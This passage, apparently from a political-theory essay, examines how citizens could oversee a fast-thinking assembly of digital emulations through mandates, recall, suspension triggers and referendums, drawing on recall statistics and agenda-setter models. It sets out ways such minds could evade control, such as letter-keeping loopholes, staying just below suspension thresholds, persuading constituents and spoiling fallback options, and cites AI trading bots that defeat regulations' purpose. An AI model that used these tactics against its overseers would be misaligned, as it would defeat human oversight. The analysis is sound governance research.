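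Those few people deal with about seven times as many questions a year as Swiss voters do, so it makes sense for citizens to let a standing committee of ordinary-speed politicians give the instructions. At s = 10, a weekly meeting would give the assembly new instructions every ten weeks of its own time, which seems workable. At s = 1,000, the members would wait 19 years of their own time for each meeting. Giving them a mandate for each of their 50,000 yearly proposals would also take about 700 committees as busy as the Danish one.

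### The case against strict mandates

Vandamme, a political theorist, collects four arguments against binding representatives completely. The simplest is that events can make instructions outdated. If voters elect a government to cut spending and a pandemic then closes most businesses, the government should be free to support people who can't work, and the voters may have changed their minds.

Representatives also learn things on the job. A party promises a city a new stadium, wins, commissions a feasibility study and discovers good reasons to drop the plan. This argument requires only that representatives have more time and better staff than voters, not that they are wiser.

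Another argument against strict mandates is that they can stop legislators from responding to minorities. Suppose a majority has approved a reform of unemployment benefits and, once the bill is ready, an association of the unemployed points out an unfair consequence that nobody foresaw. Legislators under a strict mandate would have to pass the bill anyway. Vandamme concedes that legislators who are free to listen to such groups can also be swayed by lobbyists with worse claims.

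Finally, delegates with fixed instructions can hardly bargain or deliberate. Two parties that have each sworn not to give way on taxes cannot form a coalition. Defenders of the imperative mandate would let delegates go home and renegotiate their instructions. Vandamme agrees that few of these defenders ever wanted delegates dismissed instantly for any departure from their instructions. But he thinks constant consultation is too burdensome for mass electorates, which face many decisions and have no assembly that a delegate could consult.

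His own proposal, the Semi-Directed Mandate, binds representatives on a few points and leaves the rest open. Each party puts six to ten key proposals on its ballot paper. Voters choose a party and may then approve or reject its proposals one by one. If a party has 1,000 voters, and 400 approve a proposal, 300 reject it and 300 leave it blank, the party has a mandate and must carry out the proposal. If 300 approve and 400 reject it, the party may carry it out but doesn't have to. If 600 reject it, the party must not carry it out.

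Under the scheme Vandamme describes, a government that fails to deliver on a mandate has to justify itself in public, and citizens who find its reasons unconvincing can start a recall. He suggests that a randomly chosen jury should first decide whether there is reason to think the government betrayed a key promise. He thinks the scheme suits countries where one party governs alone better than those with coalitions. In a summary of his article, he says that nobody has tested the scheme and that opposition parties might misuse it.

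The scheme's great advantage with fast representatives is that citizens' workload doesn't grow with s. Citizens follow up to ten promises per term, whether the assembly makes 50 proposals a year or 50,000. But at s = 1,000 the assembly would make 200,000 proposals in a four-year term, and the ten promises would leave it free on nearly all of them.

The duty to give reasons also becomes weaker. Vandamme would excuse a departure from a promise if conditions have changed, if new information shows that voters were mistaken about a policy's effects, if another policy would be fairer to a minority with a serious claim, or if the government had to compromise. After a few subjective centuries, members could sincerely invoke all four. If they moved part of the pension budget into running digital minds, they could describe digital minds as the minority with the serious claim, and perhaps they'd be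 right. The jury would have a few weeks to find any flaw in a justification that members had spent subjective centuries preparing. Citizens could avoid some of this by requiring members to get approval before they depart from a promise, because departures that citizens blocked would need no later justification.

### What speed does to an instruction

An instruction that is centuries old for the representatives may be only a few months old for the citizens who gave it, and most of those citizens will still want the same thing. The instruction may be the representatives' most accurate record of the people they serve, so its age as they experience it is not by itself a reason to drop it.

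How long an instruction stays relevant depends on its subject. Pandemics, harvests and road repairs don't speed up when representatives think faster, and an order to cut public spending lasts about as long under a fast government as under a slow one. Rules for dealings among the members, or among digital minds that run as fast as they do, can become obsolete overnight. If citizens approve a regulation for a market of such minds on Monday, the traders will have lived under it for 19 years of their own time by the following Monday. Citizens can therefore instruct the assembly most usefully about the physical world, which they also know best.

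The more questions an assembly decides, the more gaps it will find in its instructions. Suppose that instructions settle 99 per cent of questions, and that an assembly at human speed decides 1,000 questions a year, counting small ones. It will find ten gaps a year, about as many as a Swiss-style electorate could fill. At s = 1,000, it will decide a million questions a year and find 10,000 gaps, more than one an hour. To bring the number back to ten, the instructions would have to settle 99.999 per cent of questions, including many that nobody has thought of yet.

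If members must ask citizens about every question their instructions don't cover, and wait for an answer, the assembly works no faster than its voters on those questions. If members may decide these questions themselves, they act as trustees 10,000 times a year. The default rule for what the instructions leave out then matters more than the instructions themselves. Forbidding whatever citizens have not authorised makes the assembly safe but nearly useless, while allowing whatever they have not forbidden leaves it nearly free.

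Even where an instruction applies, a fast mind has centuries to find a reading that keeps the letter and loses the purpose. Imagine that a member looking for a way round an instruction has a 1 per cent chance of finding one in each subjective year. After T years the chance of success is

1 − 0.99ᵀ.

The chance that a member succeeds during a four-year term is 4 per cent at human speed and 33 per cent at ten times human speed (s = 10). At s = 1,000, it reaches 94 per cent within a hundred days. A single member who succeeds can also tell the other 99 members.

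Readers can stretch a text's meaning in good faith. The United States constitution, in force since 1789, lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942, 153 years later, the Supreme Court held that this power covered a farmer who grew wheat to feed his own animals, because many such farmers together would affect the national price. Serious arguments supported each step towards that ruling, and people still disagree about whether it was right. A member at s = 1,000 experiences 153 years in eight weeks, the same interval that the Danish committee wanted between a mandate and its use.

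Citizens could slow this process by having judges who think at ordinary speed interpret the instructions, and by requiring them to prefer the meaning that voters would have recognised when they approved the text. The members could still argue before those judges, but they could not rule on their own case as the French deputies did in 1789. The judges would have limited time, so this works only if few disputes reach them.

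### Rules, prohibitions and values

How quickly an instruction fails also depends on its form. A rule prescribes an action, such as "raise the state pension by 3 per cent a year". Anyone who can see the payments can check whether it has been followed. But a rule gives no guidance on anything else, and it can do harm in cases its drafters did not foresee. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fitting AI systems and institutions to what people value, gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they exclude members of minorities who have reclaimed the words. It also foresees trading bots that comply with the wording of financial regulations while defeating their purpose. Voters can amend a rule after each failure, but every amendment uses up one of the few decisions they can make and gives the representatives new wording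 to search for loopholes.

A prohibition limits what representatives may do without telling them what to do. "Spend no pension money on running digital minds" covers a million decisions as easily as ten, because citizens only have to identify the result they refuse to accept, not foresee each decision. Van Outryve has suggested that imperative mandates in general could work this way, by limiting the range of decisions representatives can make, and Vandamme thinks such mandates would be close to his own scheme. Auditors can check whether representatives obeyed a prohibition by looking at what they did, without having to follow their reasoning.

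Members can still get around the prohibition indirectly, for example by lending pension money to a company that spends it on digital minds. A wider prohibition that allows the money to be used only to pay pensioners and buy listed bonds is harder to evade but blocks more good ideas. Prohibitions therefore suit acts that would be disastrous or impossible to undo, where a delay does less harm than a mistake.

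A statement of values, such as "treat pensioners fairly", applies to every question and doesn't look out of date after a thousand years. But its meaning can change while its words stay the same. Edelman and colleagues consider an AI system instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might supply the answers because that helps the student pass, refuse because that helps the student learn, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. All three are defensible readings of "helpful". An assembly that has spent centuries on the meaning of "fairly" could defend many more readings of that word, and citizens would have to understand its philosophy to show that it had broken the instruction.

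The forms of instruction that cover more cases are thus harder to check. In the pension case, citizens might fix the yearly increase by a rule, prohibit transfers out of the fund, and use fairness only to guide decisions that neither settles. Members would keep some discretion, but a bad reading of "fairly" could do only limited damage.

### Representatives that extrapolate from citizens' values

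Edelman and colleagues think a better record of people's values could let representatives handle new questions without waiting for new instructions. They are partly worried about speed. A powerful company's AI system might obtain permits for a building project and displace many people before they could respond by democratic means. A public body that took months to consult them would act too late.

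Some researchers already try to close this gap by having an AI regulator guess from a population's past preferences which actions it would approve. Edelman and colleagues call this only part of a solution. Representatives who extrapolate this way "lack accountability", they write, and such systems treat preferences as fixed when people revise them as circumstances change. A list of preferences also leaves out the reasons for them. If a town voted against a motorway, the record does not show whether it objected to the noise, the cost or the loss of a wood, and each objection would imply a different answer about a railway.

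Their alternative is to build "thick models of value", which record what people care about, why, and how their values bear on one another. The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, which some of the same researchers had tested earlier. They used a language model to interview people about what they would pay attention to in hard cases, such as deciding what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

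Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. These judgments form the links of a graph, and an algorithm uses them to find the values that the group regards as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

The proposal is to train AI representatives on such graphs. They would negotiate with the company's system in real time and give justifications, based on the values of the people affected, that others could audit. A graph would fill gaps better than a slogan because it contains reasons and priorities. It also stays on file, so citizens can check a decision against what they told the interviewer, whereas they can't check one against an emulation's convictions.

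Edelman and colleagues find that preference-based systems lack accountability, but their own system would keep at least part of that problem. Predicting what citizens would approve, whether from their preferences or their values, is not the same as getting their approval. An auditable justification makes representatives answerable only if somebody audits it and can act on a bad one, and citizens could read only a tiny share of what the assembly produced at s = 1,000. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how such representatives could stay legitimate at speeds that rule out real-time human oversight, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. The 89 per cent is also only limited encouragement, since participants were judging how a chatbot should talk, and people may be less willing to accept losing when the result decides who pays for pensions.

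Errors can also accumulate when representatives extrapolate from their own earlier decisions. If each decision preserves 99.9 per cent of what citizens meant and serves as the basis for the next, only 37 per cent remains after a thousand decisions. Representatives can avoid this by basing every decision directly on the citizens' own answers. Their decisions would then be somewhat less consistent with one another, which matters because people plan their lives around past decisions and expect new ones to fit.

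A moral graph may be more useful for testing the assembly's new values than for replacing citizens' judgment. Instead of reading 274 years of philosophy, a few hundred citizens could consider a value they hold now, one that the assembly proposes, and a concrete case, and say whether a person who moved from the first value to the second would become wiser. They could do this many times a year. But a clever assembly could lead them, through small steps that each looked like a gain in wisdom, to a value they would have rejected at the start. Citizens should therefore also compare the latest value directly with their own. If they accept every step but reject the final value, either the steps misled them or they have not yet caught up with the assembly, and they cannot tell which from the graph.

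## Recall

Recall lets citizens remove a representative before the term ends, even if they can't tell whether the representative has grown wiser or more corrupt. *California recall process reform proposals analysis, October 2021* (Carrillo and Spivak, 2021) lists the steps common to recall laws in American states. Organisers apply to circulate a petition, and in some states they must give grounds for the recall. They then have a set time to collect a set number of signatures. Officials check the signatures, citizens vote, and if the recall succeeds someone else fills the seat.

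Signature requirements and deadlines can make recall easy or nearly impossible. Washington state allows 180 days to collect signatures but requires them to equal 35 per cent of the votes last cast for the office, while Rhode Island requires 15 per cent in 90 days, according to Ballotpedia's *States where state legislators can be recalled*. *Recalls Presentation to the California Legislature* (Williams, 2021) gives California's limit as 160 days. California must hold the vote on a state official 60 to 80 days after it certifies the petition.

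California used to choose the replacement on the same ballot as the recall. Whoever got the most votes won, even if more people had voted to keep the incumbent. State senator Josh Newman lost his seat this way in 2018 to a candidate with less than half the vote. He later returned to the Senate and co-wrote a constitutional amendment, Proposition 5. Ballotpedia's *California voters will decide on amendment to eliminate successor election* quotes his argument that the old rule rewarded "bad actors" who could not win a majority. Voters approved the amendment in November 2026 (Wolffe, 2026, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*). According to the California Secretary of State, the lieutenant governor will now succeed a recalled governor. Other offices will stay vacant until they are filled by appointment or by a special election, in which the recalled official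 may run. Carrillo and Spivak had advised against letting recalled officials run to replace themselves, since voters could then fire and rehire the same person.

### Recall for any reason and recall for misconduct

California voters can recall an official for any reason, but Britain's Recall of MPs Act 2015 requires defined misconduct first. The Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, lists the three grounds: a prison sentence, once all appeals have failed; suspension from the House of Commons for at least ten sitting days, after a report from its standards committee; or a conviction for making false expenses claims. Constituents then have six weeks to sign a petition. If 10 per cent sign, the MP loses the seat but may stand in the by-election. In the first such petition, in North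 Antrim in 2018, 9.4 per cent signed and Ian Paisley kept his seat.

Some American states also require grounds for a recall. In Minnesota, the state supreme court must find the alleged facts true and serious enough before anyone can circulate a petition, according to a guide from the Minnesota House of Representatives. Carrillo and Spivak think such a requirement would effectively end recall in California.

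Value drift is not misconduct, so British rules would protect a member of the 100-seat assembly from recall if that member came to believe that pension money should go to digital minds, whether the belief came from corruption or insight. Under California's rules, voters could remove the member in either case. Alaska offers a possible compromise, since Ballotpedia's *States that require grounds for recalls* lists "lack of fitness" among Alaska's grounds for recall. But a court would then have to decide whether an emulation with strange new values was unfit, which is the same question the citizens could not answer.

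### How often recall succeeds

Ballotpedia (2026), an American election-tracking organisation, counted 280 recall efforts against 395 officials in 2025. Efforts against 214 of them never reached the ballot. Voters removed 46 officials, 12 per cent of those targeted, and kept 15. Another 22 resigned after a campaign against them had begun. Ballotpedia's *2025 recall success rate behind 15-year average* (2025) puts the removal rate for 2010 to 2024 at 17 per cent, ranging from 5 to 27 per cent in individual years. Ellis (2026) reports that organisers targeted 329 officials in the first half of 2026, 34 of whom faced a vote.

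Peru has used local recall more than any other country. The Venice Commission cites more than 5,000 recall procedures there between 1997 and 2013, in almost half of the country's 1,645 municipalities. The table compares the outcomes of recalls that reached the ballot in several countries.

| Place and period | Recall votes | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 61 | 46 (75%) |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 34 | 27 (79%) |
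| Peru, 2017 | 27 | 13 (48%) |
| Poland, 2010–2014 (municipalities) | 111 | 16 (14%) |
| Taiwan, July and August 2025 (legislators) | 31 | 0 |

American officials usually lose recall votes, probably because organisers who can't find enough angry voters give up at the petition stage. Elsewhere, some recalls fail because of turnout rules. When Warsaw voted on its mayor in 2013, the governing party called for a boycott, turnout reached 25 per cent instead of the required 29, and the mayor stayed in office.

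Recall organisers in Taiwan had plenty of signatures but misjudged the voters. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency but had lost its majority in the legislature, and it joined civic groups in trying to unseat legislators of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT). A recall needed more votes for than against, and the votes in favour had to equal at least a quarter of all eligible voters. Hsu and Chen (2025), in *All 24 KMT lawmakers, Hsinchu mayor survive recall votes (update)*, report that 12 successful recalls would have given the DPP immediate control of the legislature. On 26 July all 24 targeted legislators kept their seats. Seven of the recalls met the one-quarter threshold, but more people voted against removal than for it. Another seven legislators survived on 23 August, according to Newsday (2025). A DPP councillor in Nantou County also survived a recall that July because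 too few people voted, although two-thirds of those who did wanted her out.

### Partisan use and the Venice Commission's objections

All 31 Taiwanese legislators who faced a recall vote came from the opposition. The KMT tried to recall DPP legislators in return, but none of its petitions gathered enough support (International IDEA, 2025). The campaign against the opposition was plainly partisan, though its organisers also objected to what the legislators had done, including obstructing the government and, they said, favouring China.

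American recalls also often have mixed motives. In Mesa, Arizona, organisers cited votes by a Republican councillor, Julie Spilsbury, on housing, council pay and utility rates. She had also endorsed the Democrat Kamala Harris for president, and Turning Point USA, a conservative group, helped collect the signatures that led to her removal. In Cleveland Heights, Ohio, by contrast, 82 per cent voted to remove a mayor whose critics complained of late audits, an incomplete budget and a hostile workplace. These well-known cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how common partisan recall is. They suggest voters use recall to punish unpopular policies at least as readily as misconduct. Ballotpedia (2026) counted 33 American recall efforts against 58 officials over data centres in the first half of 2026.

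The Venice Commission warns that parties can use recall against competitors and pressure groups can use it to block particular decisions. Frequent recalls may also make public office less attractive and leave officials too little time to carry out a programme. The Commission would therefore allow recall only in exceptional cases, and only against directly elected mayors, with high thresholds and courts to review the procedure. It opposes recalling individual members of a council or parliament because they must be free to deliberate. It also thinks courts, not voters, should decide whether an official has committed a crime, so it would prefer that the law not list grounds for recall.

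By that standard, citizens could not recall an individual member of the fast assembly. The Commission does accept the recall of a whole assembly, which it compares to a vote of no confidence. Latvia and Liechtenstein allow this for their parliaments. Recalling the whole assembly would make sense if its members had spent centuries together and drifted in the same direction, although it would also remove any dissenters who had tried to warn the public.

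### Whether the threat changes conduct

Hiram Johnson, one of the reformers who brought recall to California in 1911, called it the "gun behind the door". A low number of recalls could mean either that the threat makes officials behave well or that they ignore it. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, and voters recalled 46 of them in 2025. The average official therefore has little reason to fear recall, though one who does something outrageous is much more likely to be recalled.

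The evidence that recall changes conduct is mostly anecdotal. The Taiwanese legislator Hung Mong-kai kept his seat, but his support fell by about 37,000 votes and he promised to listen to the criticism. In Colorado in 2013, voters recalled two state senators who had supported new gun laws. A third resigned before her opponents could force a vote, which let her party choose her successor and keep its majority, and the gun laws did not change.

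A better test would compare similar officials who do and do not face recall, or follow the same parliament before and after a law like Britain's. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. Such a study would also need to distinguish officials who became more honest from those who merely became more timid. A fast assembly that feared recall might withhold its most shocking proposals even when they were right.

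### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from a representative's act to the vote that removes the representative. If citizens need D days to detect the act, P days for the petition and V days to hold the vote, the representative experiences

s(D + P + V) / 365 years

before losing the seat. With 30 days for detection, 60 for the petition and 30 for the vote, the window is 120 days, or 329 subjective years at s = 1,000.

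In practice, the time between a decision and a recall vote is often longer. In November 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition K, which permanently closed part of a coastal road to cars. The next month, opponents began a campaign to recall Joel Engardio, a member of the city's governing board who had supported the closure. They had enough signatures in May 2025, and voters removed him on 16 September, 315 days after the road vote.

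| Exposure window | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 7 days | 10 weeks | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| 120 days | 3.3 years | 329 years | 329,000 years |
| 315 days (Engardio) | 8.6 years | 863 years | 863,000 years |

At s = 1,000, losing the seat after 120 days is a punishment 329 subjective years away, which deters only a member who cares about the distant future. Suppose a member gives a loss 1 per cent less weight for each subjective year of delay. Losing the seat after 120 days then has 97 per cent of its full weight at s = 10, but less than 4 per cent at s = 1,000. The loss would have to be about 26 times as large at s = 1,000 to deter the member as well as it does at s = 10.

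For a patient member, though, speed could strengthen the threat of recall. A member removed 120 days into a four-year term at s = 1,000 loses more than 3,600 subjective years of office, which is a severe penalty for someone who still wants the job. But citizens can't count on this. After two centuries, a member may have tired of politics, or may care more about a cause than about the seat and gladly give up the office to advance it.

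Recall also leaves the member's past decisions in force. Removing Engardio did not reopen the road. If the assembly had already moved the pension money, citizens would need a separate decision to get it back, and by then digital minds might depend on that money.

A recall campaign would favour the fast side. The Venice Commission considers it essential that officials have a proper chance to explain themselves before a recall vote. A member at s = 1,000 with 100,000 constituents could spend a full subjective day writing a personal letter to each of them and finish in 100 calendar days. Each constituent would have an evening to judge whether the letter was an honest explanation or skilful manipulation.

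Many countries also protect officials from recall at the start of a term. In Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, voters must wait a year, which a member at s = 1,000 would experience as 1,000 years. The delay gives officials time to show results, and a housing programme still needs that year however fast the members who designed it think. But a member's values can drift in the first week. Citizens might therefore delay recalls over policy results but allow recalls from the first day if a member breaks a prohibition.

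Someone must also enforce the result. In April 2026 voters in Avenal, California, recalled their mayor and three council members, but the city council rejected the certified results and the organisers went to court. Officials outside the assembly should run the process, because if a fast assembly could decide whether a petition was valid, its members would have centuries of subjective time to find a defect in the paperwork.

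### Delegation that citizens can withdraw at any moment

Under liquid democracy, citizens can recall a delegate without waiting for a petition or a recall vote. Each citizen either votes directly or lends their vote to a delegate, and can take it back at any time. A delegate has no fixed term and holds only the votes that citizens currently lend.

Liquid democracy lets people lend their votes to delegates and take them back. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, points to its use in shareholder voting and in the governance of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In both, participation has been low, votes have concentrated among a few delegates, and people have had little incentive to take part. Votes also concentrated in Germany's Pirate Party, which let members delegate them online from 2010. A linguistics professor accumulated enough to become one of the party's most influential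 figures. Many people lend their votes because they don't want to follow politics closely, so they will be slow to take them back.

Instant withdrawal does not help citizens notice sooner that a delegate has changed. If they take a month to notice a change in a delegate at s = 1,000, the delegate has already held power for 82 subjective years. If only 5 per cent of the lenders are paying attention and all of them withdraw, the delegate keeps 95 per cent of the votes.

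False alarms would also do more harm, because citizens could remove an honest delegate in an afternoon over an unchecked rumour. They could require seven days' notice before a withdrawal takes effect, but a delegate at s = 1,000 would experience that week as 19 years in office, with the threat of recall no longer restraining it.

Delegates who can lose their votes at any hour also have a strong reason to watch public opinion. A delegate who reached an unpopular but correct conclusion about digital minds might hide it and keep saying what citizens expect. A corrupt delegate would do the same, so citizens would lose one of the few early signs of drift.

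### Automatic suspension

Automatic suspension can work before any citizen notices a problem. For example, a computer could block a member's access to public money as soon as more than 1 per cent of the pension fund leaves in a day. The computer can detect this in less than a second.

Stock exchanges use similar rules to halt trading when prices fall sharply. China introduced one in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after its main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days. Investors who feared being unable to sell may have rushed to sell before the halt and pushed prices down faster. The regulator abandoned the rule that week.

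A trigger that seldom misfires at human speed could misfire often in a fast assembly. Suppose it wrongly suspends a member after one in 10,000 innocent decisions. An assembly that makes 1,000 decisions a year at human speed would have one false alarm every ten years. At s = 1,000, it would make a million decisions a year and have 100 false alarms. If ten of those million decisions were real betrayals and the trigger caught nine, citizens would have to investigate about 109 suspensions to find the nine deserved ones. A less sensitive trigger would require fewer investigations but miss more betrayals.

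Members would also learn to stay just below the limit. If the trigger is 1 per cent a day, they can move 0.9 per cent a day and transfer a tenth of the pension fund in twelve days. A limit on the yearly total would stop that trick, but members could devise others. At s = 1,000, those twelve days give a member 33 years of thinking time. Members might also try to set off a rival's trigger, for instance by arranging for large payments to fall due on the same day. Citizens could keep the limits secret, but then honest members would not know what to avoid.

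### Suspension first, judgment later

People could also suspend a member on suspicion and judge the case afterwards, but this can go wrong. In May 2017 a court suspended Dorin Chirtoacă, the mayor of Moldova's capital, Chişinău, while prosecutors pursued corruption charges against him. A recall vote in November failed because fewer than a third of eligible voters took part. By then he had been out of power for about six months without a conviction, which an emulation that kept running at s = 1,000 would experience as about 500 years. A Council of Europe body later concluded that the suspension had violated the European charter on local self-government.

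If a petition alone could suspend a member, whoever organised the petition would gain power even if voters later rejected the recall. Taiwan's legislature has 113 seats, and the DPP held 51 in 2025. If the law had suspended all 31 targeted KMT legislators until their votes, the DPP would have held 51 of the remaining 82 seats and could have passed any bill it wanted. Voters would then have reinstated all 31, but the laws passed in their absence would have remained in force.

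A temporary substitute from the same party would preserve the balance of votes, but might share the drift that caused the suspension. Citizens could instead block only the acts that are hardest to undo, such as large transfers of money, and let the member keep voting. Accusers would then gain less from false accusations, but the member could still persuade colleagues to carry out the same plan.

Whichever rule citizens choose, somebody must judge the case. Vandamme would use a randomly chosen jury to screen recalls over broken promises, and such a jury could judge a case within weeks. Faster judgment would require judges who think faster, and citizens would then have to trust those judges as well as their representatives.

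### Copies and replacements

Recall may do little to deter a member who has copies. If each copy cares about the others as much as itself, the member could betray the voters and accept removal while the others benefited. Recall would be a stronger deterrent if it barred every copy from office, but that would also punish copies that had split off long before the offence and had no part in it.

Jurisdictions differ on whether a recalled official may stand again. Taiwan bars recalled legislators from the by-election, while Arizona, Nevada, North Dakota and Wisconsin automatically add the recalled official to the replacement ballot. If representatives could be copied, these rules would have to define who counts as the same candidate, because a ban on only the recalled member would let a copy with the same memories and values stand the next day.

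A ban on all copies would be too broad, because some copies share little or none of the recalled member's drift. Suppose citizens recall a member at s = 1,000 after a year in office. A copy made the day before the recall has lived through 997 of the member's 1,000 subjective years since the election, and would be a useless replacement. A copy made on election day and stored since then has lived through none of them, so restoring it would give voters somebody much closer to the person they chose.

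Other replacements also have problems. A colleague from the assembly knows the work but has lived through the same centuries in the same surroundings as the recalled member. An ordinary citizen newly made into an emulation would start with familiar values but would have much to learn. At s = 1,000, eight years of study would take only three calendar days, but the newcomer would probably have to learn from the existing members and their records, and might absorb their values too.

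Replacing the member may solve the problem if personal ambition caused the drift, but if life in the assembly caused it, the newcomer will drift as well. Hanson estimates that minds become inflexible within a few subjective centuries. On that estimate, citizens would need another replacement in about 110 days, which is less time than the 120-day recall in the example takes.

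## Ratification by popular vote

Ratification keeps a law from taking effect until citizens approve it but leaves the lawmaker in office, whereas recall removes the lawmaker and leaves the law in force.

### How Swiss voters ratify laws

In a mandatory referendum, a measure takes effect only if citizens vote for it. Switzerland requires one for constitutional amendments and for joining bodies such as the European Union, according to *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a fact sheet from the Swiss parliament's staff (Parlamentsdienste). These measures need a majority of both voters and cantons, the states that make up the country. Ordinary laws go to a vote only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures, just under 1 per cent of the electorate, within 100 days of the law's publication. A simple majority of voters then decides. If opponents collect too few signatures, the law takes effect without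 a vote.

Swiss citizens rarely force a vote on the laws they can challenge. According to Bühlmann (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, parliament passed 402 laws and decrees that were open to challenge between 2015 and 2021, and opponents forced a vote on 28 of them, or 7 per cent. From 2000 to 2021, challengers won about a fifth of the votes they forced. At those rates, voters strike down one or two of every hundred laws open to challenge. Voters used to reject laws more often. *Politics* (2024), a leaflet from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, reports 209 such votes since the nineteenth century, in which voters accepted only 58 per cent of the laws. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that the veto is weak, because a parliament that expects a challenge may write laws that voters will accept.

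The Swiss parliament has some control over what voters get to decide. Important rules must take the form of a law, but parliament largely judges what is important, and the annual federal budget never goes to a popular vote. Parliament can also declare a law urgent and put it into force at once. If the law is meant to last more than a year, citizens can still force a vote, but a law they reject can stay in force for up to a year after its adoption. An assembly at s = 1,000 would live under the rejected law for up to 1,000 subjective years, and it might declare many laws urgent. Late votes also favour the law. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes a 2005 Venice Commission report, which observed that voters are readier to oppose a law that is not yet in force than one they have seen applied.

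Consent by silence would protect citizens very little from a fast assembly. At s = 1,000, about 13,700 proposals would be inside their 100-day period at any time, and challenging 7 per cent of them would mean 3,500 votes a year. If citizens could manage only ten votes a year, nearly all the other proposals would take effect unread. If every proposal required a vote, only ten a year could take effect. Citizens would probably need to require votes on acts that are hard to undo and accept silence for the rest. They should write the list of acts that require a vote themselves, since an assembly that decides which of its acts are important can keep the important ones off the ballot.

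### What a take-it-or-leave-it offer is worth

Even when citizens must approve a measure, the assembly chooses which measure to offer them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much the proposer gains from this power. In their model, the proposer is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget voters will accept. Voters can't amend the proposal, and if they reject it, they get a fallback that the law fixes in advance. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe this as a Hobson's choice, for example between overcrowded schools and whatever bond measure is on the ballot.

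Suppose a policy, such as public support for digital minds, can lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers outcomes nearer to it, and the median voter's favourite is 50. If the assembly proposes x and the fallback outcome is a lower number q, the halfway point between them is (x + q)/2. Voters above that point prefer the proposal and voters below it prefer the fallback. The proposal therefore passes as long as the halfway point is no higher than 50 (counting a voter who is indifferent as a yes), which means that

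x ≤ 100 − q.

An assembly that has drifted to 90 will offer whatever acceptable point is closest to 90.

| Fallback outcome | What voters would accept | What the assembly gets | Distance from the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 (it proposes nothing) | 10 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 |

If the fallback is 30, voters approve 70, which is as far from the median voter's favourite as the previous policy was. The median voter therefore gains nothing from the referendum, even though it is free and fair. If the fallback is 0, the assembly gets the 90 it wants, because voters prefer 90 to 0.

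Requiring approval for more things can therefore make voters worse off, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". If the assembly may go up to 45 without a vote and needs approval only to go further, the outcome is 55. If it needs approval for any amount and rejection means 0, the outcome is 90.

They also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. The department therefore gains if the old bridge decays. In the model, it can't cause that decay because the fallback is outside its control, but an assembly that also maintains the bridges could let them decay.

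A veto thus protects citizens best when they can live with the result of saying no. Voters can reject a pension budget that includes a transfer to digital minds if last year's budget then stays in force, but they will probably accept it if refusal means that nobody's pension arrives in January. Ordinary-speed officials should run whatever continues after a refusal, so that the assembly can't spoil it before the vote. This safeguard works less well for rules on trade among digital minds, because even a well-maintained fallback may be intolerable to traders who think as fast as the assembly.

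### Oregon's school budgets

School districts in Oregon nearly met the model's conditions. Local officials proposed a budget each year, and voters had to approve any spending above a legal limit. The limit was based on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. Some districts could run their schools within it, but in many others it was at or near zero, and in a few places schools closed for several months because voters rejected the proposed budgets.

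In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that voters took the threat of closure seriously when the fallback fell below about $211 a pupil. Officials in districts just below that level proposed 14.3 per cent more spending than those in districts just above it.

Many voters also thought the fallback was worse than it was. Oregon's state government gave districts an average of $229 a pupil whether or not the local budget passed. If voters had known this, nearly every district would have been above the line. Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters overlooked 97 per cent of the money. So a fast assembly need not make the fallback worse if it can make voters believe that it is worse. Somebody independent should therefore tell voters what would happen if they voted no.

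Voters eventually approved all 111 budgets, 69 at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Of the 42 that were initially rejected, 16 came back unchanged, three came back slightly larger and only ten shrank by more than 2 per cent. A study in Michigan suggests how an unchanged budget could pass. A proposal that had failed there passed in identical form at a second vote, in which more women with school-age children took part. The prospect of closed schools may have brought them to the polls.

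Repeated votes also give a proposal more chances to benefit from a favourable turnout. Suppose most voters oppose a measure, but it has a 20 per cent chance of passing on any given day because of who happens to vote. If the assembly resubmits it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

A later change in Oregon law allows a more direct test of the fallback's importance. From 1987 to 1990, districts that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This strongly supports the model, because the state changed the fallback while officials kept their power to propose the budget.

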